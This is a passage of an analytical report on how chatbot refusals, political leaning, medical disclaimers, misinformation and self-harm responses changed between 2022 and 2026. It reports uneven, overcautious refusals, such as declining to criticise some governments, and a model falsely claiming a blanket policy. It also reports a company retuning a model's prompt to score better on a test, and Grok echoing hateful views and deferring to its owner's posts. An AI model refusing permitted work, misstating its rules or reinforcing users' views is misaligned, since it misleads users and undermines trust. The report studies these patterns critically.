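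At its launch, SpeechMap found that OpenAI's models had become more reluctant on political prompts over time, while the general trend was toward less reluctance. A later SpeechMap update ranked 19 companies and research labs by their recent releases, giving the newest the most weight. OpenAI came 16th and Anthropic 18th, even though Anthropic had improved a great deal. A ranking doesn't measure change, but OpenAI's low place and its small improvement in the think tank's test both suggest that the February 2025 promise did not greatly increase what its models would write. OpenAI may still have kept the promise, because the Model Spec promised only discussion, while SpeechMap asks models to argue for a position.

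#### A new system prompt for grok-4-fast

xAI's models usually scored above 90%, but its new grok-4-fast scored only about 78%. After SpeechMap published that result, someone at xAI asked for a retest and said that the company had changed the system prompt to reduce refusals. The score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% with reasoning turned on (a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering) and from 77.9% to 97.9% with it off.

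This before-and-after comparison is unusually clear because the model's name, the test and the judge stayed the same, and xAI named the one thing it had changed. With reasoning off, the share of requests that the model did not complete fell from 22.1% to 2.1%, far more than chance could explain. xAI was adding its own instructions to grok-4-fast in the API, so using the API doesn't always remove a company's instructions.

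xAI made the change in response to the test, so the new scores may overstate how much the model changed on other requests. The company didn't publish a result for a second set of prompts. A later xAI model, Grok 4.20, scored 98.2% with reasoning on but 62.6% with it off, according to SpeechMap's *xAI loses top spot on lab leaderboard to Mistral AI*. SpeechMap suggested that xAI might have tuned the model's behavior only in reasoning mode.

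#### A new judge

In 2026 SpeechMap replaced its judge model, a November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok-4.1-fast. The main reason was cost, which fell from $9.91 to $0.66 for each model tested. The project then had the new judge relabel all 569,000 saved responses from 269 models, so the effect of the switch can be seen by comparing the old and new labels.

| Share of responses labeled complete | Old judge | New judge |
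|---|---|---|
| All 269 models | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| Microsoft's Phi-3 mini | 53.7% | 64.3% |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | 82.5% | 74.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9% | 29.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 20.8% |

The overall score barely changed, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The new judge moved about 11,100 responses from complete to evasive and about 9,600 from evasive to complete. Labels rarely changed in clear cases, with only 849 responses switching between complete and refused. In all, about 5% of the labels changed.

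For individual models, the change of judge could matter as much as a new release. Anthropic's overall score fell from 42.9 to 39.3 when the same responses were relabeled. If SpeechMap had used the new judge only for new models, its scores would have shown a decline at Anthropic that never happened. Relabeling everything avoided this, but scores published before the switch can't be compared with those published after it.

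The new judge also comes from a company in the ranking, xAI, but there is no sign that it favored that company, whose score moved by no more than one point. It gave lower scores to several models that already scored poorly, including Anthropic's, and higher scores to older and smaller models whose responses were often muddled. The underlying problem is that evasion is hard to define. When SpeechMap tried several judges on a sample with many difficult cases, most agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time.

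### Criticism of governments

Chatbots can refuse fewer requests on average and still refuse many on particular subjects. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 on criticism of governments and leaders. It chose five places that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

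Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. In every place, the Board sent each prompt five times for each of four targets, such as the head of state by name or the government as a whole. A reply counted as a refusal if the model declined or avoided the task, for instance by writing a limerick with no criticism in it. The automatic labels matched the human ones for 97% of a separate sample of 390 replies.

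The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles III all five times it was asked, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. It sometimes falsely said that it would not make such material about any political leader.

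The gap varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. The rates were 1% and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0% and 30% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often in both groups (23% and 24%), while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The Llama result doesn't contradict Meta's claim of refusals below 2%, since Meta used other prompts, but it shows that a user who wants to criticize a particular government can learn little from a single average.

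The Oversight Board fears that models are spreading the effects of repressive laws to users elsewhere. The researchers sent the prompts from Australia, where those laws don't apply, and the models cited them directly in some refusals. But the Board says it can't determine the cause, and two of its results suggest that the laws alone don't explain the gap. Taiwan doesn't restrict such criticism, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. And when the prompts asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a government or leader instead of a flyer or poem, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. Caution about disputes involving China, or about the safety of protesters, might explain part of the gap.

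The test setup probably lowered the refusal rates. The Board turned off the cloud services' optional safety filters and used the system prompt to tell the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. It also measured each model only once, in March 2026, so the study shows a gap between subjects, from 14% to 34%, but can't show whether that gap was growing or shrinking.

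## 2022 to 2026: warnings and refusals on health, self-harm and false news

A wrong answer or a missing warning about health, breaking news or self-harm can hurt the person who asked. Chatbots' caution on these subjects has changed since 2022, but not in one direction. Newer models add far fewer disclaimers to medical answers, and by August 2025 the main chatbots had stopped declining questions about false news stories. On self-harm, OpenAI reported large improvements in 2025, while a campaign group reported the opposite. A 2026 study found that nearly all chatbots recommend help at once, but that newer versions stop recommending it sooner if the user declines it.

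### Medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou measured how often models' answers include a warning that the model is not a doctor. They asked 17 language models 500 questions based on common patient searches, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also asked models that can read images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. They submitted each question or image to each model three times.

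An answer counted only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. Advice to see a doctor did not count.

| Release year | Models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek | 7.5% |
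| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

For the journal version, titled *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, the researchers queried all the models through the API between late February and mid-April 2025 rather than following them over the years. That kept the prompts, settings and labeling the same for every model, which makes the comparison between generations fairly clean. The study can't show what ChatGPT told its users in 2022. The GPT-3.5 Turbo available in 2025 was probably a later version than the one ChatGPT launched with.

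The yearly figures appear to be simple averages over the models, so they depend on which models the researchers chose. In the 2024 group, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, so the other eight averaged a little over 1%. Most models had therefore already dropped the disclaimer by 2024, and the decline was less gradual than it looks in the table. The share of answers with a disclaimer also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

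For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and the simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The GPT-4o snapshots are better evidence of a decline. Under the same product name, the May 2024 snapshot added a disclaimer to 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August snapshot to 1.7% and the November snapshot to none.

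### Whether fewer disclaimers are less safe

Models that diagnosed medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64), but when the researchers analyzed each image type separately, the correlation was statistically significant only for mammograms. Newer models tend to be more accurate and give fewer disclaimers, so the correlation doesn't show that companies removed the warnings because accuracy had improved. The companies don't publish enough for outsiders to know why disclaimers became less common.

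Higher accuracy might make up for the missing warnings, depending on how users react to warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model gives unsafe advice in 20% of its answers, and its disclaimers lead half of its users to check with a doctor. Then 10% of users act on unsafe advice. A newer model gives unsafe advice in only 10% of its answers, but without a disclaimer only one user in ten checks. Then 9% of users act on unsafe advice, almost as many as before, even though the error rate has halved.

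Sharma and colleagues tested models rather than people, so they don't know how many users would have checked an answer because of a disclaimer. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, has warned that users may trust health information too easily without one. That is plausible, but a disclaimer on every answer doesn't help readers tell bad answers from good ones, and they may learn to skip it.

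Errors were still common. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team graded 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 primary care questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. GPT-4o was one of the models that had almost stopped giving disclaimers.

The old disclaimers were not well placed either. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 13.7% of answers about emergencies and 0.3% of answers about medicines and their interactions, where a mistake can be just as serious. Returning to the 2022 approach would therefore add few warnings to answers about whether two drugs are safe together.

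The decision not to count "see a doctor" also matters, because an answer that omits "I am an AI" but tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance scores zero, although most people would call it careful. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* rates 908 answers from four models on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice, and compares the ratings with the urgency of each question. This broader measure seems closer to what matters for safety. Sharma's study shows a real decline in one kind of sentence, but that is weak evidence that medical answers became more dangerous overall.

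One study, *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education*, tracked health answers over time. It collected daily advice about ear-tube surgery from three systems between 1 August and 11 October 2025 and checked how well the advice matched clinical guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's AI search answers showed no significant trend. ChatGPT 4o's match with the guidelines fell by about 5.8 percentage points over the 72 days (p = 0.024). With three systems tested, chance alone would produce at least one trend that strong about 7% of the time, so the decline is suggestive at best.

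### False news stories

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has audited the leading chatbots since July 2024. In each audit, according to Euronews (2025), it asks every chatbot about ten false claims, using three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Ten chatbots therefore produce 300 replies, which NewsGuard sorts into debunks, repetitions of the false claim, and non-responses, where the chatbot declines to answer.

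In NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), the chatbots repeated falsehoods 18% of the time and gave no answer 31% of the time. A year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), they repeated falsehoods 35% of the time and always answered. The table adds NewsGuard's results for July, September, October and November 2024 and for July 2025. Its last column excludes non-responses.

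| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | No answer | Debunked it | Falsehoods among replies that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

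The fall in non-responses is large and fairly steady, and there is little reason to doubt it. The doubling of falsehoods is much less certain. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it would have reported a fall in falsehoods from 30% to 20%. The rate then rose by 15 points in one month, almost as much as in the year between the two August audits.

The choice of claims probably explains much of this. NewsGuard picks new claims for each audit from stories that are spreading at the time. Each audit uses only ten, so two or three that are unusually hard to check can raise every chatbot's rate. The two August audits used the same three styles of question and tested the same ten companies' products, but the claims changed, as did models behind the products and what the products could look up. The audits are therefore a reasonable record of what users encountered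 each month, but a poor measure of how much the chatbots themselves changed.

NewsGuard's headline also used a different measure from its earlier reports, which gave a "fail rate" that combined falsehoods and non-responses. By that measure the chatbots improved, from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release. Non-responses fell by 31 points, while debunks rose by 14 and falsehoods by 17. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much worse it is to confirm a false story than to say nothing about it, and for propaganda about a war it is probably much worse.

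#### How web search changed the task

Between the August audits, companies trained chatbots to decline fewer prompts and gave them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Before they had web access, chatbots asked about last week's news could either explain that their training data ended earlier or guess. With search they can find an answer, but they must also choose which websites to rely on. NewsGuard says that Russian influence operations and others take advantage of this by planting stories on little-read sites where chatbots will find them.

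Later evidence partly supports that explanation. In a July 2026 experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has also found more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

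The Decoder reported that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated almost half. Gaining web search can't explain this decline, because Perplexity was already a search-based service in 2024. Harder claims, or more planted stories by 2025, are better explanations. Each chatbot's score comes from only about 30 replies, so Claude's 10%, the best result in August 2025, means three falsehoods.

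#### The repeats in 2026

NewsGuard now runs the audit quarterly. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). That rate is lower than in August 2025, higher than in August 2024, and well within the range of the monthly results, so it has shown no clear trend since 2024.

The July 2026 experiment looks more favorable, but its design was different. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, using a neutral and a leading question for each and no malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, even though NPR counted muddled answers as failures. They also left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines did. The earlier audits lacked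 this comparison, which matters because a user who gets no answer from a chatbot will often turn to a search engine.

Publishing a correction doesn't always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published articles on those images and claims.

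### GPT-5 against GPT-4o on self-harm

On 14 October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, said that GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o, the model it had replaced in ChatGPT. The group had sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The group also found GPT-5 more likely to keep risky conversations going.

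The Center blamed safe completion, GPT-5's new safety training, saying it blocked unsafe output less effectively than the old system of refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Comparing the two models can't establish that safe completion was the cause, because they differ in much besides their safety training. Safe completion did better in OpenAI's own experiment, which isolated the method, but OpenAI judged safety by its own policy, which allows general information on many dangerous subjects. The Center could reasonably call some of the same answers harmful, particularly if the person asking were a teenager.

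OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT by the time the Center published. In September it had begun testing the switch to another model in sensitive conversations. On 3 October it updated the default model to recognize distress better and guide people toward outside support, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The Center's results may therefore describe a GPT-5 that most ChatGPT users no longer had.

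Two weeks after the Center's statement, OpenAI described that update in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and said it had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the share of test responses that met those standards.

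| Subject | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

By these figures, failures fell by 89% for psychosis, 61% for suicide and 94% for reliance. None of these is between 65% and 80%, so the headline range probably comes from a different set of conversations.

OpenAI wrote the standards, changed the model to meet them and reported the results, so the size of the improvement is not independent evidence. The results from before the update are more persuasive, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its earlier failures. GPT-5 had fallen short in almost a quarter of the suicide-related tests, which gives the Center's complaint some support.

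OpenAI and the Center still disagree on whether GPT-5 was better or worse than GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that outside experts who reviewed over 1,800 answers for OpenAI found 39–52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Both sides compared the same two models, but they used different prompts and different definitions of a bad answer, and they may have tested different versions of GPT-5. Running the Center's 120 prompts on GPT-4o and on GPT-5 before and after 3 October, with one set of judges, would have shown how much the update mattered.

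### What chatbots do when the user declines help

Most tests of this kind score only a chatbot's first reply. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) examined later replies in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each, a simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. When the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a friend, the user declined and asked to keep talking to the chatbot.

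The script repeated this up to ten times, stopping early if the chatbot no longer recommended help, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Persistence is the number of refusals, from 0 to 10, after which the chatbot still recommended outside help.

In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended help in its first reply, nearly always naming a specific service, and the 17 chatbots were practically identical in this respect. California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services since January 2026. The chatbots differed after the first refusal, with average persistence ranging from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

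#### Newer versions and their predecessors

In all five pairs of consecutive versions in the set, the newer version persisted less (each P ≤ 0.04). The researchers tested the older versions on 2 September and the newer ones on 30 September, through the API, with the same script, settings and judge models and no system prompt. Each version had 150 conversations, so random variation in a single reply is much less of a concern than in most of the studies above.

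| Older → newer version | Still recommended help after all ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about the user's safety | Conversations with a new referral after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | 55% → 26% | 90% → 83% | 97% → 97% | 79% → 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | 66% → 21% | 95% → 78% | 97% → 99% | 89% → 55% |
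| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 99% → 89% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 5% | 99% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 → Sonnet 5.5 | 0% → 0% | 20% → 12% | 97% → 99% | 37% → 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | 0% → 0% | 13% → 3% | 91% → 100% | 59% → 76% |

Average persistence fell in all five model lines, but the drop was large only in the two OpenAI lines, where it fell by about half. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna together, so both drops may reflect one change in its training. The changes at the other two companies were very small. Both Claude lines started near zero and had almost no room to fall. Gemini 3.8 Flash persisted through 9.33 refusals on average, compared with 10.00 for its predecessor, but 12 of its conversations ended early only because it returned an empty reply. Without those, its average is 9.75.

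The labels for the main result, whether each reply contained a referral, are fairly reliable. Mistral Small labeled the replies during the conversation, and Grok 4.3 gave the same label for 98.6% of them. The measures of what else the chatbots said are less certain, because Nepal and colleagues checked Grok's labels against a human reader's only for the first 11 chatbots they tested, which included none of the newer versions.

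#### Whether less persistence is less safe

Nepal and colleagues caution against assuming that newer versions are safer, but they don't claim that more persistence is always better. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation to seek help almost every time, yet asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies after a refusal. The Claude models stopped recommending help almost immediately but asked about safety nearly every time.

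Opus 5.5 also returned to the referral after the change of subject in 76% of conversations, up from 59% for Opus 5. A counselor might similarly ease off when someone refuses and raise the subject again later. GPT-6 Luna's results are harder to defend, because it gave up sooner than its predecessor, returned to the referral much less often, and asked about safety in 54% of its replies about medieval history, down from 91%.

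Chatbots also adjusted to the severity of the disclosure, more so later in the conversation than earlier. When the user had expressed an intention to act, they persisted through only 1.26 more refusals than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. After the change of subject, they returned to the referral in 68% of conversations involving an intention to act, compared with 40% of those involving a passive wish to be dead.

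Suicide-prevention courses for laypeople teach them to find out why a person doesn't want help, but only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was getting in the way. Chatbots that gave up sooner also tended to be more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). The label for that behavior is the least reliable in the study. When four judge models read the same sample of replies, the share they gave this label ranged from about 15% to 35%.

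These results come from the API, and consumer apps may behave differently. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) found in *Online Harms AI Audit* that ChatGPT's app was safer than its API, but they could not tell whether the app's safeguards or the different models it served were responsible. The closest Nepal and colleagues came to testing the app was "chat-latest", the API name for the model ChatGPT currently uses. It never lasted through all ten refusals, while GPT-5.6 Luna, tested on the same day, did so in 66% of conversations.

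## 2025 to 2026: political leaning becomes a stated target

Researchers who found that ChatGPT's political scores had moved could rarely say whether OpenAI had intended it. The causes of Grok's changes are easier to trace because Elon Musk, who controls its maker xAI, publicly complained about particular answers and promised to change them, and because xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. That year the US government also set out to buy only language models it considered neutral, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias. They defined neutrality differently, so a model that does well by one definition can do badly by another.

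### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

Grok is both a chat assistant and an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies publicly to users who mention it. Early in 2025 it named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, until xAI changed the system prompt to stop it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company blamed a former OpenAI employee and withdrew the instruction, but Grok's answers stayed milder. In April it still did not repeat the criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could explain this, as could different search results, which include posts from X.

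Early on 14 May, Grok's X account started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies about unrelated subjects such as a dog picture and a baseball player. xAI said that an unauthorized change to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", VentureBeat reported. Newsday reported that an employee had made the change. xAI restored the old prompt and began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company, now called SpaceXAI, still has a public collection there of prompts for the chat assistant and the X account. In the first published instructions, xAI told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

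In June a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in the US tends to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. PolitiFact reported that, over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday 7 July and adds that Grok was supposed to substantiate such claims. On 8 July Grok's X account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

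Willison at first blamed the published instructions. On 12 July xAI blamed three other instructions, which it said it had identified by experiment. These were that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human. According to xAI, they made Grok reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. Willison could not find the first instruction in the history of the published prompts, so that history is an incomplete record of what xAI told Grok. The software developer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the prompt triggered behavior that xAI's training had done too little to prevent.

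xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. Users soon noticed that when they asked the new model for an opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts first. xAI said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder (2025). Meanwhile it added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis".

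| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | Change in its answers | xAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Don't name Musk and Trump as sources of misinformation | Milder answers about both, even after xAI withdrew the instruction | Blamed a former OpenAI employee |
| 14 May | Give a specific response on a political topic | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | Disowned as unauthorized |
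| 6 or 7 July | Assume media viewpoints are biased; don't avoid politically incorrect claims | Linked the left to more violence since 2016, after avoiding the question in May | Not disowned |
| By 8 July | Don't be afraid to offend; match the tone of the post | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | Disowned as undesired |
| 11 July | Don't blindly trust secondary sources such as mainstream media | More than half of 41 survey answers further right than in May | Not disowned |
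| 15 July | Politically incorrect claims allowed again; don't follow Musk's stated beliefs | – | Disowned the searches for Musk's views |

xAI never disowned the general instructions to distrust the media and make politically incorrect claims. It withdrew its permission for such claims after the Hitler posts but restored it a week later, which is good evidence that it wanted the effect.

### Retesting Grok with its old prompts

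The New York Times measured the effect of these changes in an analysis published in September 2025. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes.

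Those counts alone are weak evidence that Grok moved right overall. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, tossing a fair coin for each would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. If all the other answers had also moved right, making the split 27 to 14, the chance would still be about 6%.

Answers that changed in the direction of a new instruction are more persuasive evidence. On 8 July, Grok answered that the number of genders was potentially infinite. Three days later, after xAI had instructed it not to trust mainstream sources blindly, it answered that there were two and called the earlier idea "subjective fluff". The Times also tested the version that xAI sells to businesses, which does not have these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

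The Decoder does not report whether the same model answered under every prompt. If the same model was used, the retest isolates the effect of the prompts but leaves out any changes Grok 4 brought for users. If the reporters used Grok 3 for the May prompt and Grok 4 for the July ones, the new model may explain part of the difference.

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, instead points to fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). It cites a July 2025 exchange in which a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered misinformation and disinformation, Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version answered low birth rates. One night is enough time to edit a prompt but very little to retrain and check a model, so this example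 fits the Times' explanation better. The searches for Musk's views are better evidence for Brookings' explanation, because xAI itself said the model needed fixing. Prompt edits and fine-tuning probably both contributed.

A year later, Grok was still not consistently right-wing. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the Washington Post asked six models political questions in mid-2026 and recorded whether each answer gave left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both.

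| Model | Answers with only left-wing arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more purely right-wing answers than any other model, and on trans rights it argued only the side that Musk has publicly taken. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, and if that is the number, Grok and Claude differ by only one answer in this table. The Post limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side, so the figures probably exaggerate how one-sided the models are in ordinary use. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is more reliable than either model's figure because both models had the same word limit.

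### Seven chatbots and a change of government

In a study published in late 2025, Brookings examined whether chatbots changed as politics in Washington did. It used the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, which has 16 questions and places people on a scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". It tested five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok) and two from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search.

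The baseline came from Rozado (2024), who gave 11 political tests to 24 models and found that most of the conversational ones leaned left. Brookings copied Rozado's wording, asked each question three times in new chats and entered the most common answer. When a chatbot declined, the researchers told it up to five times to choose an option.

Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass. The other mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. But the Pew quiz classed the same Grok as an "establishment liberal", on the left side of its scale, so Grok's shift depended on the questionnaire.

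The study could hardly have detected a political shift in two of the five chatbots. Gemini kept refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, refused far more often than Sonnet 4 had, and sometimes said it was picking an option arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. Claude's willingness to answer had therefore changed a good deal between versions, but a quiz could not score that as a change in political leaning.

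Brookings was looking for larger changes, so its result is compatible with the small rightward shifts that others have found, including one in a 36-week study of three companies' models. Suppose one version of a model disagrees with a statement 90% of the time and the next only 60%. The most common of three answers from the new version will still be "disagree" in about two tests out of three, so a method that keeps only that answer will usually miss the change.

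The government also probably did not cause the shifts that researchers did find. The shift in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 occurred between versions that OpenAI released before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Grok's shift followed Musk's own complaints, and by then Musk had fallen out with Trump.

Deliberate steering had uneven results in the two conservative chatbots. Arya was the furthest right on both questionnaires, but its three answers to the same question differed 42.5% of the time, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly", for example. Truth Search scored on the left on both questionnaires even though it cited only conservative outlets. It runs on the search service Perplexity, and Brookings found little sign that Truth Social had adjusted anything except the sources.

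### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Brookings, it sought to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order does not directly regulate the chatbots that the public uses, but a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to train one model for both the government and the public.

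Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias very broadly. The concepts it quotes from the definition include unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, which are all more common in left-wing arguments than in right-wing ones. A test built only from those examples would detect only left-wing bias. Brookings also knew of no industry-wide benchmark for political bias, so officials had no agreed way to compare models.

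If the order was meant to move mainstream chatbots toward the center, the Post's figures for GPT-5.5 suggest that it had achieved little after almost a year. But the figures don't compare chatbots before and after the order, and a model that gives one-sided answers to short questions can still follow a federal agency's instructions to be neutral.

### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI published its own definition in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), three months after the order. It had first held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Its test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. For every topic, one question is neutral, one leans mildly liberal, one leans mildly conservative, and two are emotionally charged versions of those positions. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security,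 humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user claims the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't used.

A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying it;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one of several legitimate perspectives when the user didn't ask for one side;
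- declining to engage without a valid reason.

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%, which would put them between roughly 0.075 and 0.097, depending on which older model is the baseline. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity the most.

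By this definition, a neutral model gives the same facts, reasoning and range of views however slanted the question is. The score doesn't show whether a bias leans left or right. Telling a user, as the model's own opinion, that the rich should pay more tax counts as the same fault as arguing for lower taxes. GPT-5's better score is therefore not evidence that it moved toward the center, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 scored further left than GPT-4o on the Political Compass.

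The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. OpenAI checked the model's scores against reference answers, but Brookings complains that outsiders have no way to reproduce the test. The scale also has no clear zero, because even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, received some penalty.

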